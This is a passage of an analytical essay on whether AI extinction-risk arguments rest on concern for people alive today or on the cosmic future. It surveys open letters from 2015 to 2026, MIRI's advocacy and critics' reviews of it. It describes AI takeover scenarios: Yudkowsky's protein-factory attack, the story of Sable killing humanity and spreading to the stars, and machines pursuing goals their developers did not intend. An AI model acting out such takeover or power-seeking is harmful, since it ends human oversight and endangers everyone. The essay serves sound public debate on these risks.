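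In April 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander compared the two ways of making the case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He thought telling people that they and everyone they knew might die was more persuasive than appealing to the long-term future, and that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagreed about what to do. He allowed a few exceptions, such as trying to improve civilization's values, or working to raise economic growth very slightly because the gain would compound over centuries. Much of MacAskill's book, published that August, is about values. Even if Alexander was right about persuasion, MacAskill's main worry about AI could still depend on longtermism.

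Shulman and Elliott Thornley then worked out the cost-benefit case in detail. In their calculation, described earlier, the benefits to Americans already alive are enough to justify the cost. They accepted that this method wouldn't justify funding everything a longtermist wants, and their main example was shelters where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild.

Suppose a shelter costs $1 billion, holds 1,000 people and has a 1% chance of being needed. It saves ten lives in expectation, worth $70 million at $7 million each, so it fails a cost-benefit test even though it might be the only reason humanity survives. Thornley and Shulman suggested that governments could also count what citizens would willingly pay for humanity's long-term prospects. At $5 each, Americans would provide about $1.7 billion a year. That is real support for (b), but far short of the unlimited priority of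 (c).

Nearly all of these calculations are about deaths. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, says that transformative AI deserves attention on many moral views and calls its work complementary to longtermism but "not reliant on it". Yet the agenda lists disempowerment separately from extinction and says it would make the future substantially worse than if humans had stayed in control. If the people living through disempowerment were comfortable, most of that loss would lie outside their own lives.

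### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill has since focused even more on the long-term future. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 series for the research group Forethought, he separated the chance that civilization survives from how good its future will be if it does. If the chance of survival is 80%, but a surviving civilization would achieve only 10% of what it could, the expected loss from failing to survive is 2% of the best possible future (20% of 10%). The expected loss from failing to flourish is 72% (80% of 90%), which is 36 times as large.

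*Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought in January 2026, turns this into a test for any proposed action. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, with *b* for doing nothing useful and *x* for the action. Counting a catastrophe as worth zero, the gain is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The left-hand term is the benefit of greater safety, and the right-hand term is the benefit of a better future. The paper's world government would prevent extinction but make the future worse, so the terms are +0.01 and −0.05, respectively.

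Bostrom could ignore the right-hand term if nearly every future were either worthless or close to the best possible. He suggests that good civilizations would correct themselves, but the paper argues that a dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid any moral argument that could change his mind. Different groups might also divide the universe between them. If a third of it went to people with excellent values and the rest was largely wasted, the future would be worth about a third of what it could be. Small changes in who controlled which parts could then matter enormously.

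The figure of 36 depends heavily on the assumption that survivors achieve only 10%. If they achieved 90%, the loss from failing to survive would be 18% and the loss from failing to flourish only 8%, so survival would again be the higher priority. The size of the universe becomes relevant again in choosing between these assumptions.

The paper imagines a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, living on Earth or beyond, free and wonderfully happy, with little suffering among animals or machines. Most people would call this close to the best anyone could hope for. But roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, and if value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a utopia confined to our solar system achieves almost none of the possible value. A reader who doesn't accept that galaxies full of happy people would be vastly better than one happy solar system has much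 less reason to put flourishing ahead of survival.

The paper concedes that, on ordinary intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving up the common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. One way to capture this is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be. The paper objects that there seems to be no matching limit on how bad it can be, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If only the good has a limit, and our solar system could nearly reach it, then even a one-in-10²² chance of a universe optimized for misery would make human survival bad in expectation. This uncomfortable result comes from adding up suffering across all the reachable stars, and a reader who distrusts such sums for happiness may distrust them here too.

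The paper also describes a second way lock-in could happen, through space settlement. Stars are so far apart that a group holding one might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, so whoever settled a region first could keep it indefinitely. According to the paper, some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, though this is a judgment about hypothetical wars and a technology that does not yet exist.

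Some of its advice would make sense even if humanity never settled space. It recommends spreading power so that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern AGI, and requiring governments to renew major treaties on digital rights instead of letting them run forever. People alive today could want both for their own sake. It also recommends a temporary ban on claiming or settling territory in space, which would almost entirely benefit people who don't yet exist.

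## Open letters and expert statements, 2015 to 2026

Since 2015, AI researchers, company leaders and public figures have signed a series of joint statements on AI risk. The people who draft these statements have a few sentences, rather than a book chapter, to explain why a disaster would be bad, and every signatory has to accept the wording.

The Future of Life Institute organized many of the best-known open letters and expert statements on AI. It began with the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), released in January 2015 (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). A longer research agenda of the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), accompanied the letter. In January 2017, people at the institute's conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked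 laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025, its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. Scientists from China and Western countries have issued statements since October 2023 at meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science* in May 2024. A coalition of religious groups, labor unions, campaigners and AI researchers issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026.

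| Text | Loss it names | Who bears the loss | The far future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 letter | "Potential pitfalls" | Society | None |
| Russell and colleagues, research agenda | Unemployment, unsafe systems, loss of control; a threat to humanity, in a quotation only | Workers, society, humanity | None |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | Unclear | A "profound change in the history of life on Earth" |
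| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 letter | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | "Our civilization" | None |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 sentence | Extinction | Presumably all humans | None |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Loss of control, catastrophe, existential risk | Humanity, "within our lifetimes" | None |
| "Managing extreme AI risks", 2024 | Mass death, loss of the biosphere, marginalization or extinction of humanity | People and other living things | None |
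| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 statement | Economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom, dignity and control, security risks, "even potential human extinction" | People in general | None |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Replacement of humans in work, relationships and decisions; concentrated power | Workers, children, families, citizens | A clause on "humanity's future options" |

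### From pitfalls to replacement

None of these texts mentions other galaxies or the number of people who might one day live. Future generations hardly appear either, except in a February 2024 letter about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. In it, the institute and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked governments for solutions that would serve later generations as well as the present one.

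The 2015 texts recommend so little that the risk of almost any serious loss would justify it. Russell and colleagues compared research on AI safety to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably never burn down. If a house is worth $300,000 and has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, a premium of about $300 is reasonable, whatever the owner thinks about people in the distant future. But the comparison supports only what they called "a modest investment", since the same risk would not justify waiting ten years to move into the house.

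The word "existential" is ambiguous in the Asilomar principles and in the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues, so people who understood it differently could sign the same text. Bostrom's definition includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a reader who knows it can take the word to cover the far future. Most people probably take it to mean a threat to our existence.

The March 2023 letter is as much about who should make decisions about AI development as about what could go wrong. It asks whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and says that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. It does not use the word "extinction". One footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report alongside a well-known 2021 paper about the harms of existing language models, so the letter was already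 addressing readers with quite different worries. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* not only leaves out the cosmic future but rejects one version of it. Its signatories condemn "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Moravec would have belonged to that fringe. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person".

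One of the declaration's 33 principles is that nobody should design AI systems that deserve legal personhood. If consciousness is what would make a machine deserve personhood, the coalition is recommending the unconscious machines that Tegmark had called a risky gamble. That choice carries little risk for people who care about humans and not about what fills the galaxies afterwards.

Another principle is that AI must not "severely limit humanity's future options". This resembles MacAskill's worry about lock-in, and it is the only demand in the table that concern for people now alive might not be enough to justify. Still, a parent who wants her grandchildren to be able to change their government cares enough about the future to accept the principle.

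### How twenty-two words came about

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canada's parliament that he had initiated the 2023 sentence. He said that for most of his time in the field, human extinction was a taboo subject, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The sentence was meant to end that silence. The Center for AI Safety said in a short preamble that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge requires that people who share a worry also know that the others share it, and a public list of names achieves this without any argument.

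Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the organizers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached the main AI companies, where some employees signed. By the launch, more than 350 people had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for people who had expressed such fears only in private.

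Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The Columbia Journalism Review said more bluntly that the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the launch post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the more a statement includes, the more likely it is that someone whose name you want will disagree. The pause letter two months earlier had contained a specific demand, and few people at the leading laboratories signed it. The heads of those laboratories signed the one-sentence statement, which didn't require them to stop building AI, and they kept building it.

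### Alongside pandemics and nuclear war

The signatories agree that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers to society, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks said that countries had cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. He also said that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before COVID-19, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He was comparing how governments should respond to the three dangers, and did not say that they were equally likely or equally bad.

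Whether nuclear war and an AI disaster are equally bad depends on whose lives count. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, after which humanity would recover, while AI would kill all 8.2 billion. If only present lives count, the AI disaster is 1.6 times as bad, and it makes sense to put the two side by side. If the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's lowest estimate also count, it is about two million times as bad. One LessWrong commenter objected on similar grounds that nuclear war doesn't belong next to AI because it can't cause extinction.

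The comparison therefore fits concern for people alive today better than concern for the cosmic future, though someone who ranks AI far above nuclear war as a risk can still agree that it belongs on the list.

The comparison also led at least one person to sign who didn't believe in the extinction risk. Two days after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed because he would put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons. He considered it "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

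Calling something "a" global priority is a version of (b), the claim that preventing the danger deserves serious effort, rather than (c), which ranks the danger above everything else. Krueger himself has since moved to (c), reasoning in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026) that other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

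This argument doesn't mention the stars, but it proves too little. A flood barrier that protects a city for twenty years has served its purpose even if everyone dies the year after. Extinction would cancel only later benefits, and how much to spend on preventing it still depends on its likelihood and how much the spending would help.

### One sentence and several moralities

Toby Ord and the environmental writer Bill McKibben both signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Ord wants humanity to fulfil its potential over trillions of years and would accept people deliberately choosing to become something else. McKibben wrote a book in 2003 against re-engineering human beings. They could agree on the statement because almost every moral theory condemns killing everyone alive.

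The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes a "consensus view" that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. People disagree about what else would make it bad. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some people, including Torres, think that only the process can be bad. On this view, a catastrophe gets worse as it kills more people, but once the last person has died there is nothing further to regret. Others agree with Parfit that the last deaths make the catastrophe enormously worse.

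Even David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, distinguishes killing people from other ways of bringing that about, so he could consistently want governments to stop a machine from killing everyone.

The agreement would break down if extinction involved no early deaths. In Tegmark's Descendants scenario, people raise robot children and gradually stop having human ones. Torres favors the view that this is not wrong if everyone freely chooses it. McKibben would presumably be appalled, and Ord's judgment would depend on whether people had deliberately chosen successors worth having. The 2023 sentence could leave this disagreement unresolved because it used the word "extinction" without specifying how it would happen or what might come afterwards.

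### What the silence about space can show

These texts may show that human survival is enough to make the case about AI, since thousands of people have asked for research, for a pause, for AI risk to be a global priority and for a prohibition, all without appealing to the cosmic future. But a joint statement contains only what all its signatories can accept, so it is weak evidence of why each of them signed.

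The explanation from shared minimums accounts for people's motives much better. The organizers at Asilomar kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants supported it. Even if half the participants had cared about the galaxies above all else, the principles would have been the same.

The signatories of the 2015 letter included Yudkowsky, Ord and Bostrom, who had published his estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives a few months before. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, two AI researchers who have often dismissed the fear of superintelligence, also signed. They could all agree on the letter's reference to "potential pitfalls". Tegmark helped write the research agenda, which contains nothing about settling space. Two years later, he published a chapter on powering civilizations with black holes.

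Krueger's own fears also go beyond the 22-word sentence he initiated. When Mattila asked him in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* which outcomes worried him most, he began with the end of humanity. He then described futures in which people survive but machines treat them like pets or farm animals, or in which humans are "confined to Earth, while AI is exploring the rest of the universe". He also worried that the owners of AI companies might end up with all the power.

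However, many people support these demands without any visible interest in space. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the evangelical leader Walter Kim both signed the 2025 statement. The American Federation of Teachers backed the 2026 declaration. It is unlikely that all of them were privately motivated by humanity's future in space.

The number of signatures can't show whether survival justifies the demands. The 2023 sentence states a conclusion without premises, so the justification has to come from arguments such as the earlier one about 82 million lives.

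The 2025 statement is a harder case than the sentence because a prohibition might last for decades. People alive today would miss any benefits of superintelligence, possibly including much longer lives. A LessWrong commenter made this point about pausing AI in 2023, and concluded that supporting a pause requires either a high estimate of the danger or a strong concern for future people.

The 2025 statement reduced what people would have to give up by calling for a prohibition only on superintelligence and praising AI tools that might bring better health. If such tools could provide most of the benefits, people alive today would lose little even under a very long ban. Johnnie Moore, another evangelical leader who signed, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" for this reason. If he is wrong, the case for a long ban requires either a large risk or concern for more than the people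 now alive.

### Asking people why

Signatories' individual statements are better evidence of their motives than the text they sign together. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes thirteen supporters of the 2025 statement. Only two, Russell and Mark Beall, mention extinction, and none mentions space or distant generations. The actor Stephen Fry feared a power that we could "neither understand nor control", and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to companies that want to "turn us all into slop junkies".

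A publicist chose these remarks, though, and would have had good reason to leave out any mention of Dyson spheres. The blogger Zvi, whose remarks no publicist selected, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed because everyone might die and people might lose control over the future.

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked how likely a disaster is. The research group AI Impacts ran the largest in late 2023, with 2,778 participants. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. These answers concern the factual half of the argument, and two researchers who both answer 10% may disagree completely about what would be lost.

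Pollsters have mostly asked the public about policy. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result because the 95% includes people with no opinion.

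In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose online between pairs of opposing statements. In one pair, 80% chose keeping humans in charge with strong oversight, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Few people would choose an option worded like the second one, and the answers don't show whether voters were thinking of their jobs, their children or the end of the world.

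In an experiment published in 2019 as *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber adapted Parfit's three outcomes. They asked members of the public to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Participants strongly favored preventing extinction, but only about a quarter agreed with Parfit that the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three quarters when the researchers told them that survivors would go on to build a wonderful civilization.

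Most people seem to think first of the deaths when they hear "extinction". This suggests that the 2023 statement appealed to the general public mainly through concern for people alive now, though many also care about the long future when someone raises it. The finding is weaker evidence about the signatories, since philosophers such as Ord have thought about Parfit's question for years.

Talk of extinction does not seem to crowd out other concerns about AI. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about a catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about a catastrophe.

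Nobody seems to have put Parfit's question to the signatories of the statements. In 2023 a LessWrong commenter suggested something similar, asking all the signatories to rate a list of specific risks. Two further questions would help show which stakes mattered to them. Would they still have signed if they knew that humanity would die out peacefully in 200 years anyway? And would they still have signed if the machines that killed everyone went on to fill the galaxy with happy minds? Someone who answers yes to both doesn't need the cosmic future as a reason to sign. Someone who answers no to the first was relying on a long future, though not necessarily one in space. Someone who answers no to the second cares more about whether minds are happy than whether they are human.

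## "Everyone dies" and "humans in control": advocacy from 2022 to 2026

The 2023 statement on extinction had to satisfy hundreds of signatories, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could choose their own words when they appealed to the public. They led with the death of everyone alive. That choice needs explaining, because Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that the Future was far more important to him than his own life.

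### Dying with dignity

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and that people should help it die with dignity. The post's title was partly an April Fools' joke, but the pessimism was serious. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity.

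On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. But among people now alive, the first increase would save about 8 million lives in expectation and the second nearly 1.4 billion. The scale makes sense for someone who expects many projects to build on each other, since ten doublings of the odds would raise a 0.1% chance to about 50%.

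Yudkowsky also argued against acting as though an unlikely plan will succeed, even if almost all of humanity's expected value lies in worlds where it does. Very large stakes tend to make this seem rational. He replied that people rarely stop at one such assumption, and that after a few they are planning for a world they don't live in.

In June he published a list of 43 points about why advanced AI would kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of that list. He thought most of the danger comes from having only one try, because engineers normally learn from their failures and nobody would survive this one. Developers would therefore have to train an AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, and hope that its good behavior lasts once it is strong. In his example of an attack, the AI orders proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which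 builds microscopic machines that enter people's blood and kill everyone at once.

Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. He would accept a machine that performed some vital task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". His point was about engineering. He thought that anyone who could make a machine spare some people could make it much safer with only slightly more effort. So the low bar doesn't show that he cared about the species and not much about the individuals in it.

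The 2022 list mentioned galaxies mostly in passing. For example, Yudkowsky imagined going back four years in time whenever a machine "destroyed all the galaxies". The later edition is more direct, describing self-copying probes that spread at nearly the speed of light from "the former location of Earth" and turn every galaxy within reach into something of insignificant value. So MIRI's writing did not simply become less concerned with the cosmos over time. But this passage adds nothing to the argument that machines would kill people, because it begins after the Earth is gone.

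### The call to shut it down

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't just decide not to build artificial general intelligence, because others would catch up if the leading companies held back. Restraint would only buy time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. In a March 2023 article for TIME, he proposed something close to that, calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a ceiling on computing power that would come down as training methods became more efficient.

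His reasons were almost entirely about people alive today. He expected "every single member of the human species" to die, along with all other life on Earth. He quoted an email from his partner about her daughter Nina, who had just lost a tooth, and wrote about the grief of thinking that a child won't get a chance to grow up. The article mentions an alien civilization only to help readers imagine a machine that thinks millions of times faster than they do.

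Yudkowsky also wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk that a nuclear power would retaliate. He later explained that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. On the earlier assumption that a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people and AI would kill everyone, cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point would justify up to 1.6 points of added risk of nuclear war, even counting only people now alive. If AI is almost certain to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believed, present lives are enough to support his conclusion, without counting an enormous future. If the danger is 2%, removing it completely would justify only about 3 points of added risk.

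### Two footnotes about a good future

MIRI was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, but it spent most of its history researching how to make such AI safe. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained why it would now put policy and public communication first. Its leaders had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, but had become somewhat more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's article had been TIME's most visited page for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer had opened a forum on AI by asking guests for their probability of doom. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) dated the first cuts to its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, so its pessimism about research came before the public's interest in ChatGPT.

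In a communications plan that May, MIRI (2024) said it wanted policymakers to understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, "including their children". It gave three reasons for being so blunt. First, other organizations were already offering a milder version, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Second, audiences were tired of political speech and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, governments would not take a step as drastic as a worldwide shutdown unless they heard the full message.

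None of these reasons involves a change in what MIRI valued. In January, writing for readers who already knew its work, MIRI named both human extinction and "the loss of the future's potential value". In May, writing about how to persuade politicians, it talked about their children. MIRI also wrote in a January footnote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and in a May footnote that it wanted humanity to build such systems once people knew how to do so safely.

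The forum post *Positive visions for AI* gives several explanations for why people in AI safety now say less about the good that AI could bring: those who expect extinction soon concentrate on preventing it, people working on policy avoid science fiction to look less weird, and recent progress has drawn attention to practical research. Urgency explains MIRI's choice fairly well, but a wish to look normal does not, since MIRI had rejected advice to save its credibility by sounding less strange.

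The hope for a safe superintelligence matters most when people decide what should end a ban. According to the January update, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think that humans at their current level of ability should not attempt alignment at all. They would rather enhance human minds first, perhaps by uploading them to computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people. Many supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which condemns plans to alter or replace humanity, would presumably be horrified by this proposal. They can campaign with MIRI for a ban while disagreeing completely about what should follow it.

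### The argument of the 2025 book

Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, used the sentence "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" to present an argument by Rob Bensinger that the United States shouldn't race to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares made it the title of a book for general readers in September 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build machines that outdo people at almost every mental task.
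2. Developers grow these machines instead of designing them. They adjust billions of numbers until a machine performs well, without understanding how it works.
3. A machine that succeeds at hard tasks will pursue goals persistently, as though it wants things.
4. It won't want what its developers intended. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting other things, such as ice cream.
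5. Very few goals are best served by keeping people alive and free.
6. People would lose a conflict with such a machine, and nobody would be left to try again.

The show notes to *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Soares, sum up the second step by calling current systems "grown not crafted". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must ban developing superintelligence by treaty. They suggest a limit on unmonitored computing as low as eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

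The book looks beyond the Earth in places. A parable about birdlike aliens who care deeply about the number of stones in a nest shows how arbitrary one species' values can look to another. The book also uses space probes as an example of machines that engineers can't repair after launch. It comes closest to the cosmic argument at the end of a story about an AI called Sable, which destroys humanity and then spreads to other stars, where it may kill alien life before that life has built a civilization.

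The parable and the probes are illustrations, and others could have replaced them. The end of Sable's story makes the disaster worse for a reader who might have taken comfort in life elsewhere. But everyone on Earth is already dead by then, which is reason enough for a ban.

A ban would also deprive people alive today of any benefits superintelligence might have brought them. If the book is right, they would lose nothing, because superintelligence would have killed them. Bostrom replied to the book in 2026 that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds superintelligence.

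### Would it really be everyone?

William MacAskill, who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, found Yudkowsky and Soares's book disappointing. In a short review, he objected that they moved too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophe, since a machine could have slightly wrong goals without wanting to seize power. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, thought the claim that humanity gets only one try depended on a sudden leap in ability, which the book had not properly defended. If machines improve gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a weak machine's failures may not resemble those of one strong enough to take over, though people could still learn something from them.

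Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who hopes to build general intelligence, was more hostile. He argued that intelligence and values develop together in practice, so a highly intelligent mind is unlikely to have the barren goals the book predicts. Yudkowsky had believed something similar in the 1990s. Goertzel may be right about minds that grow up among people, but nobody has yet shown that greater intelligence reliably makes machines kinder.

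Some readers of MIRI's 2024 communications plan had already questioned whether anyone could know how such a conflict would end. One commenter accepted that chemists can predict where a reaction will settle, but saw no good reason to expect one particular outcome from general AI, let alone one in which all humans die. Another gave MIRI's usual answer, that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish. This answer works because people can still predict that Stockfish will win. But the rules of chess define winning, whereas a superintelligence would win by achieving its goals, and whether anyone survived would depend on what those goals were.

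In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have almost no use for people. A human paired with a chess program plays worse than the program alone, and doctors who use AI to help with a diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. Being useless would be fatal, though, only if the machine also gained something by getting rid of people.

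*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* answers the suggestion that people, like horses, could survive after losing most of their usefulness. It replies that people kept horses because they liked them, and that the horse population still fell by more than 80% after its peak around 1910. The same fall today would leave at most 1.6 billion people. That would be the worst event in human history, as the text points out, but it would not kill everyone.

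The best reason to expect survivors is that sparing people would take so little of the machine's resources. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A machine with even slight concern for people, perhaps picked up from the human writing it learned from, might leave them that much, or it might spare them as part of a bargain. The size of the universe is a reason to doubt the book's title, because the more a machine can get elsewhere, the smaller the share it gives up by leaving the Earth alone.

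Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is an equally tiny share of his wealth. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a completely indifferent machine to spare people. But a billionaire who cared even slightly about the stranger might well pay, so the analogy doesn't rule out survivors if the machine cares slightly about people. It would also have to care about them in the right way, since it might otherwise keep a few humans in conditions they hated.

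Whether the "everyone" in "everyone dies" is justified matters a great deal to readers worried about themselves and their families, but much less to someone concerned mainly with the cosmic future. The post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humanity gets a tiny sliver of the cosmic endowment, too little for anyone to grow to the level of the superintelligences in charge. If 8 billion people lived comfortably on that sliver, humanity would have lost nearly all of its cosmic future without anyone being killed. MIRI led with death, the stake that most people care about, but this made its case depend more on showing that a machine would leave no survivors.

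### Keeping humans in control

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* (2026), he told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that people don't know how to keep superintelligence under control.

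An AI takeover need not kill anyone, and Christiano had estimated the risks of takeover and mass death separately in an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*. He put the chance of a takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Readers could therefore take any of these three numbers as his probability of doom, depending on what they think is at stake.

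Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This position goes further in principle than that of MIRI, which would regard never building it as a tragedy. But MIRI wants development to stop now, whereas Altman and Brockman would let it continue up to each limit.

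One proposal for limiting AI models' ability was to measure it by how well they predict text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could stay within the limit and still build a model that nobody could control.

People might also give up control on purpose. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, both argued for keeping humans in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering free will. He said AI should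 remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

The distinction is clear enough for one car, but less clear if machines draft the laws, advise the ministers who vote on them and run the offices that carry them out. People could approve each of these steps separately and still lose control of their government, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, without anyone dying.

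On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point after which it could improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

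In their reported remarks, none of these speakers appealed to other galaxies or to the number of people who might one day live. Their claims are easier to defend than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because a machine could take control without killing everyone. The heads of AI companies can call for human control while they continue to build AI, which they could hardly do if they agreed that building it would kill everyone.

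Burnham's demand would become more controversial if it bound every later generation. Ord would allow humanity to hand its future to worthy successors if people deliberately chose to, and MIRI hopes for a superintelligence that people can trust. A permanent rule that humans must stay in charge could prevent both. People alive today would probably lose little by accepting it, but someone who thought that machines might govern far better for millions of years could regard it as a terrible mistake.

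## Cosmic passages as evidence for critics, 2021 to 2026

MIRI mostly put its hopes for a safe superintelligence in footnotes. Émile Torres, who once wrote a book defending longtermism, thinks passages like these reveal the real purpose of the warnings about AI. Since 2021, Torres and several other critics have collected what Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their colleagues wrote about galaxies, digital minds and posthumans. They argue that the people who warn about AI want much the same future as the people racing to build it, and that ordinary humans have little place in that future.

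### From climate change to TESCREAL

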